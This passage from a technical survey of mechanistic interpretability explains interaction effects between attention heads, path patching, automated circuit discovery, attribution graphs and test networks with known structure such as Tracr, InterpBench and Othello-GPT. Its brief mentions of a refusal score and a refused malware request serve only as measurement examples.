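where $m$ is a mask, $k$ runs over sets of parts, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of parts in set $k$ that the mask removes. Each term keeps its sign when the mask removes an even number of the set's members and changes it when the number is odd. For the two backup heads at the start of this section, the coefficients are ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each head and ¼ for the pair. With neither head removed they add up to 0, and with both removed they add up to 1.

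Kang and colleagues choose masks that mix the coefficients in groups. If only a few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them. Systematic changes to the masks then flip that coefficient's sign in a pattern that shows which set it belongs to. SPEX reads this pattern despite noise by using an error-correcting code of the kind used to send data over unreliable connections. The method handled inputs of about 1,000 words and predicted the output up to 20 per cent better than methods without interactions. It can fail when many coefficients matter.

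SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold with the same accuracy. When a large set of inputs has a strong coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In two tasks, when a set had one of the strongest coefficients, more than 80 per cent of its subsets with one member fewer did too. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees, which build up combinations one input at a time, and reads the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

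The trees work less well when a large set matters but its subsets don't. Backup isn't such a case, even though removing either head alone has no effect. Each head still has a Fourier coefficient of −¼, because removing it has an effect in masks that also remove the other head.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They measured accuracy on 120 questions under 5,000 random masks, studying three layers (96 heads) at a time, and used the fitted map to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than models pruned using the Lasso, which had no interaction terms, or the best of 5,000 random masks. Interactions accounted for more of the response in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

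This is good evidence that interaction terms help when removing many heads, but weaker evidence about how the intact model works. Each random mask removes about half of the 96 heads, so the map describes a heavily altered network. Measuring accuracy can also produce interactions between heads that contribute independently to the logits. The head study used at least as many measurements as testing every pair would have, since 96 heads form only 4,560 pairs. But testing only pairs would have missed interactions among larger sets and shown little about the effect of removing dozens of heads.

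### Name movers, backups and negative heads

Researchers can use the Alice and Bob sentence to study interactions between heads whose roles they already know. The task is called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of such prompts right.

Earlier research had found three Name Movers, which write the correct name; two Negative Name Movers, which suppress copied names; and eight Backup Name Movers. The backups can do the same job as the Name Movers and become important when the Name Movers are missing. Erramilli measured how the three groups interact.

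On the original sentence template, replacing the Name Movers' outputs with their averages lowered the margin by 0.463. Doing the same to the backups lowered it by 0.350. An additive map predicts that replacing both groups together would lower the margin by 0.813, but it actually fell by 1.869. If the margin started at 1.5, Bob would still be ahead by 0.687 according to the additive map, but the real ablation would put Alice ahead by 0.369.

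The name "backup" describes what these heads do on this task, which may not be their general purpose. Rushing and Nanda report that the same heads also move names in other text. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names on this task too. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the earlier group usually removes that signal before the later group receives it. Repair would then result from how the network divides its work, without any mechanism dedicated to replacing damaged parts. This can't fully explain repair in attention heads, since Rushing and Nanda's informal observations suggest that some basic types, such as heads that attend to the previous token, don't get repaired.

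The Name Movers interacted even more strongly with the negative heads. With mean ablation, removing the Name Movers alone lowered the margin by 0.304, and removing the negative heads alone raised it by 2.270. If these effects simply added, removing both groups would raise the margin by 1.966. Averaged over the same eight combinations of sentence frame and name order, it rose by only 0.136, and the difference of 1.830 is the interaction. Erramilli's explanation is that once the Name Movers are gone, the negative heads have much less to suppress, so removing them no longer helps Bob much.

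This interaction was the largest of the three in all eight conditions, with both mean and zero ablation. Group size doesn't explain the result, because there are only six ways to pair a Name Mover with a negative head and 24 ways to pair one with a backup. Per pair of heads, the interaction between Name Movers and negative heads was 6.8 times as large as the one between Name Movers and backups with mean ablation, and 5.3 times as large with zero ablation. These are averages over groups, so they don't show which individual heads interact. Removing all three groups together produced a further effect, beyond the separate and pairwise effects, of 0.319 with mean ablation and 0.601 with zero ablation.

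### Complete removal and typical masks

An interaction that is large when whole groups are removed may help little in predicting the effects of smaller changes. Erramilli tested this with 240 masks that removed various numbers of heads from each group, using 256 pairs of names and one template. The starting model had no interactions, but it let each group's effect depend on how many of its heads were missing, so removing four backups could have more than twice the effect of removing two. On held-out masks, this model's average error was 0.386 logits and its $R^2$ was 0.752.

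Erramilli then added one interaction at a time, in the form of a product such as

$$q_P q_E = \frac{n_P}{3} \times \frac{n_E}{2},$$

where $n_P$ and $n_E$ are the numbers of Name Movers and negative heads removed. The table sets the results beside the interactions from complete removal, averaged over the eight conditions.

| Pair of groups | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation | Average error with this term | $R^2$ with this term |
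|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and negative heads | 1.83 | 1.68 | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Name Movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Backups and negative heads | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.386 | 0.754 |

Adding the interaction between Name Movers and negative heads reduced the error by a third. Adding the backup interaction reduced it by only about 2 per cent, although this interaction was more than half as large as the first in the complete-removal test. Including all three terms brought the error down to 0.236.

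The two tests give different results because they use different masks. Complete removal covers only the case where every head in both groups is missing. If masks removed each head with a probability of one half, one in 32 would remove all three Name Movers and both negative heads, but only one in 2,048 would remove all three Name Movers and all eight backups. Erramilli didn't draw his masks this way, and he deliberately included more with at least two Name Movers missing. Still, most partial masks leave some route for writing Bob's name, so the sharp loss from removing every route has little effect on the average error.

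The more useful test depends on how the map will be used. Someone who plans to disable both groups needs the complete-removal result, because the map could fail badly in that case even if its average error were low. Predicting the effect of removing a few heads requires a test on masks that remove only a few. Erramilli's prediction test covers only mean ablation on a single template, so the evidence that the same interaction ranks first is stronger for complete removal.

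### When pair terms add nothing

Erramilli's experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B had the opposite outcome. The readout was the refusal score described earlier, used here only as a number to predict. The parts were eight directions in the residual stream, one at each of eight layers between 5 and 26, which he found by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. He fitted the maps on pushes of relative size 0.5 and 1.0, and tested them at 0.75 on 128 new combinations of pushes and 224 new prompts.

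A calibrated additive map with 20 adjustable numbers reached an $R^2$ of 0.983. Adding all 28 products of two layers, for a total of 48 numbers, raised the $R^2$ to 0.984, but the average error also rose, from 0.00379 to 0.00380. Erramilli had decided beforehand that a 5 per cent reduction in error would be large enough to matter. The 95 per cent interval for the change in error ran from a 3.6 per cent increase to a 5.7 per cent reduction, so the test detected no gain but didn't quite rule out one large enough to matter.

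Qwen-2.5-7B is far larger than GPT-2 small, so a larger model doesn't necessarily need a more complicated map. But Erramilli also intervened differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small, he removed the outputs of heads already known to back up or suppress one another, while in Qwen he pushed the activations along directions chosen for a different reason. Other parts of Qwen, or larger pushes along the same directions, might still show strong interactions.

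## Tracing the routes between parts

An effect map shows how much each part matters but not where its output goes. If patching head A lowers the readout by 2, A may have added less to the final vector, or it may have changed what a later head B copied, or both. To find out, researchers measure edges, which run from one part to a later part that reads its output. Because the residual stream is a running sum, A's output is a separate term in the input to a later part C. That term is the edge from A to C, and an experimenter can replace it without changing what any other part receives.

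A network has far more edges than parts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks but about 32,000 edges, because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. (The queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them.) *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends starting with large units, such as the residual stream at each layer, and tracing edges last.

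### Path patching

Suppose A affects C, and B lies between them. Ordinary patching doesn't show whether A affects C only through B or also directly, whereas path patching separates the two routes.

Suppose A outputs 3 on the original prompt and 1 on a second prompt. B reads A's output and adds minus half of it to the stream, which is −1.5 on the original prompt and −0.5 on the second. C sums the outputs of A and B and doubles the total to produce the readout.

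| Patch | C receives from A | C receives from B | Readout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | |
| A, for every reader | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Only the edge from A to C | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −4 |
| Only the route through B | 3 | −0.5 | 5 | +2 |

For the third row, the experimenter patches A but freezes B at its original output. For the fourth, they patch A, save B's new output, and insert it into a run where C receives A's original output. The direct effect is −4 and the effect through B is +2, so B cancels half of A's direct effect, which ordinary patching can't show because it measures only the total.

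The two effects add up to the total here because every step is linear. When a step is not linear, routes can interact, just as parts can. For example, if C could not output less than zero, the direct effect would shrink to −3, and the two effects would sum to −1 while the total stayed at −2.

Whether an effect counts as "direct" also depends on which parts the experimenter freezes. When Wang and colleagues traced the Alice and Bob task, they froze the other attention heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so a direct effect of one head on another in their results may have passed through an MLP block.

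Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to whole routes from input to output. A network with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, has four such routes, because information can pass through each block or skip it. They give each route its own copy of the input:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four routes through a two-block network receive the same prompt, the network gives its ordinary output. To test the claim that only certain routes matter, the experimenter feeds the original prompt to those routes and a different prompt to the rest, then checks whether the output stays the same. The number of routes doubles with every block, so GPT-2 small, with 24 blocks, has nearly 17 million.

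They used this to test a well-known explanation of how transformers repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". According to the explanation, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" attends to a token marked "N" and copies it. The explanation identified the right heads, but in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, its routes explained only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the same tokens raised this to 48.6 per cent.

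### Searching for edges automatically

A circuit is a set of parts and edges that carries out a particular task. Researchers traced the first circuits by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each part, it replaces the value on one incoming edge with the value from a second prompt and measures how much further the network's predictions move from those of the full network. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. It then tests the next edge on the network that remains.

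One test task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the results depended heavily on the threshold, the metric and the prompts that supplied the replacement activations. On two small transformers compiled from programs, ACDC did badly when it patched in activations from other prompts and perfectly when it used zeros. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the Negative Name Movers, because removing them improves the score.

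When edges back each other up, the circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either is enough. Removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. ACDC then keeps the second because it is the only one left. Testing them in the opposite order would leave the other edge in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found a case where the order changed the result.

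ACDC also needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduces edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to edges instead of parts and can estimate the effect of every edge in three passes. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand.

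The scores were poor estimates of the real patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in those effects and were about twice the true size. The method can still find a circuit, because choosing the top edges requires only a roughly correct ranking. It fails completely if the readout is the distance between the altered and original predictions, because that distance is at its minimum in the unaltered network and every slope there is zero. Syed and colleagues recommend using their method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than their method alone.

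*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives each edge an adjustable weight and uses gradient descent to search for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour. The method scaled to the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, about 100 times the size of the models researchers usually searched at the time. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), edge pruning recovers routes more faithfully than edge attribution, but requires extra memory and changes to the model's architecture.

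### Different circuits for the same computation

If the search has to choose between interchangeable edges, two different circuits may describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

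The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences do not establish that the models copy rare and common words by different routes, because edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Circuits also varied between repeated runs on the same band.

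The tests could detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different parts for the two rules. They then applied the same procedure and found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. The negative result applies only to edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, so the models could still treat rare tokens differently at particular token positions or in features within a part.

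Many studies would have missed this because they test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of any part with at least one edge in the circuit, including many that the search had rejected. In this study, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A sounder procedure is to keep only the chosen edges during the test, repeat the search several times, and trust the edges that most runs select.

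### Splitting contributions without changing the network

Some methods trace routes using only the activations of an ordinary run. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start at the final vector and ask which of the vectors that add up to it contributed most. They keep the contributions above a threshold, move to the places those came from, and repeat. For a vector $y$ that is the sum of $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of each term is its share of the total proximity, where

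$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big),$$

and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For instance, (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to (2, 1). Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are two-thirds, one-third and zero. The third vector gets no credit even though removing it would double the first entry of the sum. The method can therefore overlook a part that suppresses what other parts add.

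Ferrando and Voita split an attention head's output into one contribution per token by treating the attention weights as fixed. Each contribution is the token's weight times a linear transformation of its vector. The procedure takes one forward pass. On 50 examples of the names task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) made the method interactive in the *LM Transparency Tool*, which they tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

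In the names task, the routes consisted mostly of heads that patching had already found, plus several general-purpose heads that were active on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita measured only the difference from the comparison prompts, as patching does. Some heads that patching had found, such as those that attend to the previous token, were important for both kinds of prompt, so they aren't specific to the task. Ferrando and Voita also showed that the choice of comparison prompt matters in the task about years. Earlier work had used a starting year ending in 01 as a neutral comparison, but the heads that compare years were active there too, since the model still has to rule out 00. Those heads became less important when the starting year ended in 00.

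The method has the advantage of needing no second prompt, but it measures a contribution's importance by its closeness to the next vector, not by its effect on the answer. A head can add a large vector that has nothing to do with the choice between Alice and Bob.

Later tools divide the flow differently but share this limitation. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) divides it by vector length. If a part adds $\delta$ to a stream $x$, its share is $\lVert\delta\rVert / (\lVert\delta\rVert + \lVert x\rVert)$. A suppressing part now gets a share, but so does a part that adds a long, irrelevant vector. In one example, Mistral 7B had to reverse 13843234 and produced 43234381, swapping an 8 and a 3. The diagram showed that an MLP block near layer 29, where the missing 8 was readable, contributed slightly less than the other parts of its layer. Brunello and colleagues then inserted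 the vector for "8" at that point. The model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end, so the change affected more than the suspected error.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, use integrated gradients to calculate how much each token contributes to each token in the next layer. They measure the attention and MLP steps separately, multiply the contributions along each route, and check whether the result matches a measurement of the whole layer. The match depended mainly on the starting point chosen for attention, and hardly at all on the one chosen for the MLP. This tests internal consistency, and they ran it only on BERT-base, a small, older model.

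| Method | Does it change the network? | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Yes | A forward pass per edge tested | Depends on threshold, metric and order |
| Edge attribution patching | No, it estimates the effect of a change | Two forward passes, one backward | Inaccurate where the response curves |
| Edge Pruning | Yes | Gradient descent over all edges | Extra memory, modified architecture |
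| Information flow routes | No | One forward pass | Can ignore suppressing parts |
| InTraVisTo | Only in its insertion test | One forward pass | Long vectors count even if irrelevant |
| LIG | No | Many gradients per layer and head | Depends on the starting point |

### Attribution graphs

All these methods draw edges between large parts, so they can show that head 5 sends something to MLP block 9, but not what it sends. Attribution graphs draw edges between learned features instead. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build these graphs by replacing the MLP blocks with a more readable substitute.

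The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

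Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the features' activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the routes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer graph combined them in the first layer. That graph is easier to read, but if the real network does pass the signal from layer to layer, the graph doesn't show it.

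The substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The substitute then reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt exactly.

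Freezing these values also makes every direct effect between features linear. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and reaches target feature $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge is $a_s w_{s\to t}$. The target's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If one feature has activation 2 and weight 0.6, another has activation 1 and weight −0.3, and an error term adds 0.4, the target's input is $1.2 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.3$. One backward pass from the target gives all its incoming edges without the approximation that edge attribution uses. The edges are exact for the substitute but may not be exact for the original network.

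Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The method takes the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales these sizes so that the edges entering each feature add up to 1. If $A$ holds the rescaled values, the influence of one feature on another over routes of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

If a token supplies half of a feature's input, and that feature supplies 40 per cent of a logit's input, this route adds 0.2 to the token's influence on the logit. Keeping only the features responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output reduces the number of features about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The influence calculation ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative, so two routes that cancel each other both count as influential.

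Most of the computation goes into training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on a single H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. This training happens once per model, and *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), lets other researchers make these graphs with existing transcoders for open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

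### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed several parallel routes. One handled the last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for that pair of digits, which then activated features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimated the size of the sum with varying precision, and one of their features responded to sums near 92. Near the end, the network combined the rough size with the last digit to get 95.

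The feature for the pair of digits is there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature that receives the two digits separately has an input of the form $h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y)$, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

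To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for either last digit suppressed the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing those for the approximate size of either number had the opposite effect. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens and added 9 to 9. When they reversed those for the final 9, it answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. The interventions are better evidence for the separate routes than for this explanation of the wrong answers.

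A graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", made on the 18-layer model, also had two parallel routes. The words "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general, and the name promoted basketball. Suppressing the features on either route greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the features on the other route.

These tests are weaker than they appear. The experimenters kept the attention weights frozen, so a direct edge between two features was almost certain to pass, and only the later steps of a route had a real chance of failing. They also usually had to push features to negative values to change the answer, and they picked the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. In a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of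 0.72 with the real effects, which is good evidence for the graphs as a source of hypotheses. In another test, they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way. The resulting changes were similar in direction one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two models diverged much further in later layers.

### Error terms and missing attention

The error terms have no incoming edges, so any route that reaches one stops there. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Error terms made up nearly everything at the scrambled words, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a network may give an answer because one feature has kept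 another switched off.

Freezing attention causes a more basic gap, because the graph can then show that a head carried information from one token to another but not why it attended to that token. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but left out the "Aunt" before it, which an induction head uses to find the right word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of option B but left out the step where the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

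Extending the graphs to attention is difficult because a head's score for two tokens is the product of a query from one and a key from the other, so the contributions to that score come from pairs of features. With 235 active features on each token, there are about 55,000 possible feature pairs per head for every two tokens, and several heads may jointly determine where the model attends. Hanna and colleagues cite work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream.

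ACC++, a 2026 method by Franco and colleagues, works directly with attention scores. Makou and colleagues describe it as splitting each head's combined query–key matrix into simpler components and tracing the flow of information in one forward pass, without patching. On the names task, run one prompt at a time, it produced circuits that grouped into families of similar prompts. Makou and colleagues therefore think some of the instability in whole-task circuits reflects real differences between sentence templates, unlike the differences they found between rare and common tokens.

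## Checking a map against networks whose structure is known

Different methods can give different maps of the same network, and nobody has a correct map of a pretrained language model to compare them with. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks they understand at least in part. The easiest case is a network whose algorithm was written by a person and turned into weights by a compiler. The hardest is an ordinary language model, where researchers can only check whether a map predicts what the model does. But the better understood a test network is, the less it tends to resemble the models people want to explain.

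### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token position without using values from other positions, as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation selects a set of positions for each position and averages their values, as an attention head does.

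One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages these marks over the current and earlier positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
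2. List the values that each operation could produce.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using hand-designed templates.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

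The compiled example has 14 coordinates: 12 for the input and two for the variables that the program calculates. It has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, so a correct effect map should show zero effect for both. Surplus layers are common in these networks, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), because Tracr assigns parts to layers by rules of thumb.

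Compiled networks are unrealistic in other ways. Most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no normalisation steps, and no two variables share a coordinate. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a linear map to compress the residual stream into fewer coordinates. The example program still worked with six coordinates instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to use a single number in place of a separate coordinate for each possible target position, so the compiler's labels no longer described the network correctly.

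Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar". Even passing these tests depends on the type of ablation, since ACDC passed when it replaced activations with zeros but failed when it replaced them with activations from other prompts.

### One detector in two bases

Erramilli used Tracr to test how the choice of basis affects the terms a map needs. Two of his programs detect a B that comes straight after an A, but one stores the result as a number and the other as a true/false pair. A third program, which reports a property of the current token alone, served as a control. Three symbols and short sequences gave only 243 possible inputs, so he could include them all.

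The compiler gives the finished detector its own coordinates, so an additive map is enough if the basis includes them. Erramilli then removed the detector's coordinates from the basis and kept only those that record the current and previous tokens. An additive map explained only about half of the variation in the detector. Adding products of pairs of coordinates raised the $R^2$ to 1.00, and the fit selected the right product, "previous token is A" times "current token is B". The control program was additive in both bases.

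A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Let $p$ be 1 if the previous token is A, let $q$ be 1 if the current token is B, and let both be 0 otherwise. The detector's value is $pq$. If the three symbols are equally likely, $p$ and $q$ are each 1 a third of the time, and the best additive prediction is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}p + \tfrac{1}{3}q - \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

The additive prediction of $pq$ is −0.11 when neither condition holds, 0.22 when only one does and 0.56 when both do, but the correct values are 0, 0 and 1. The variance of $pq$ is 8/81 and the prediction accounts for 4/81, so its $R^2$ is exactly 0.5.

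Being able to predict the detector doesn't show that the network's output depends on it, so Erramilli set the detector's coordinates to zero in the final residual stream, rebuilt them from the earlier information, and wrote the rebuilt values back. The table gives the $R^2$ of the network's output.

| Detector coordinates | Stored as a number | Stored as true/false |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
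| Set to zero | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Rebuilt by the additive map | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Rebuilt with pair terms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Always guessing the average scores zero and an output stuck at any other constant scores below zero, so the negative scores don't mean that the detector was doing harm. If the right answer is 1 in a ninth of cases, an output stuck at 1/3 scores $-(1/3 - 1/9)^2 / (8/81) = -0.5$. The true/false version scores lower because zeroing it creates the impossible state described earlier.

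The additive map scored much higher when Erramilli evaluated the rebuilt coordinates instead of the output. For the true/false version, the $R^2$ was 0.93 because most positions don't contain the pattern and the map got those nearly right. It missed the rare positions that do contain the pattern, which matter most to the output. An experimenter who checked only the rebuilt coordinates could have accepted a map that restores little more than half of the output's variation.

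The test doesn't show whether the same reconstruction would work in an earlier layer, where the rest of the network would have to process it, because Erramilli wrote the coordinates back just before the readout. As in his planted test with 64 parts, the right terms were also already among the candidates, but in a trained network nobody supplies the labels "previous token is A" and "current token is B".

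### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test networks by training them to follow a circuit chosen in advance. Their collection has 86 small transformers. Most follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the Alice and Bob task.

To make one of these networks, the researchers match each working part of the compiled network with a part of a new transformer, which also has spare parts. Training has three goals. The new network must give the right outputs. Replacing a matched part's activation with its activation on another input must affect the output just as the corresponding swap does in the compiled network. Swapping a spare part's activation in the same way must leave the output unchanged.

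The third goal is their addition to an earlier method. To see why it is needed, suppose a matched part correctly supplies $3x + 2$, while one spare part adds $x$ and another subtracts $x$. The spare parts cancel in a normal run and whenever the matched part is swapped, so a map can meet the first two goals despite them. Swapping only one spare part changes the output, which reveals the problem.

The networks used in the evaluation passed every swap test on the validation data. Parts outside the circuit also had no effect under mean ablation, but some had an effect under zero ablation. This could happen because training stops variation in these parts from having an effect but still allows them to add a constant, which only zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues say that the imposed circuits may not be entirely true, but that many researchers already regard zero ablation as unreliable.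 Either way, a circuit can be correct for one kind of intervention and incomplete for another.

They compared circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC did significantly better than plain edge attribution patching and two methods that learn which parts or edges to keep, but it wasn't significantly different from edge attribution with integrated gradients. The test may have put plain attribution at a disadvantage, because the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly as a result of training them until they passed every swap.

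Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used the known circuits as training data. They tried to make 30 more networks the same way and kept the eight that passed their checks. They then trained a graph neural network, which shares information between connected items, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. After training on 25 cases, it reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 others. It still reached 0.926 without sharing information between edges, so most of its success came from each edge's own features. Another method, fitted from scratch to each case, reached 0.950.

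The scores are high, but Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to networks of this kind. All the circuits came from similar programs and the same training procedure, so the graph network might have learned to recognise traces of that procedure that an ordinary language model wouldn't contain.

### Networks trained on a known process

Researchers can also control only the data and let a network find its own solution. They then know what information an ideal predictor would need, but not how the network stores or calculates it.

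In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Legal moves depend on the discs already on the board, so Li's team trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with more than 20 per cent for linear probes. The team then adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state for one square, and ran the rest of the network. Its predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses a representation of the board.

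In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes do work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Let $s$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product $st$, with 1 for black and −1 for white, similar to the product in Erramilli's detector. Since $s^2 = 1$, the average of $s \times st$ is the average of $t$, which is zero if the two players move equally often, so ownership alone has no linear relation to colour. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour instead of ownership. Pushing the activations along the new probes' directions also changed the predicted moves in the expected way.

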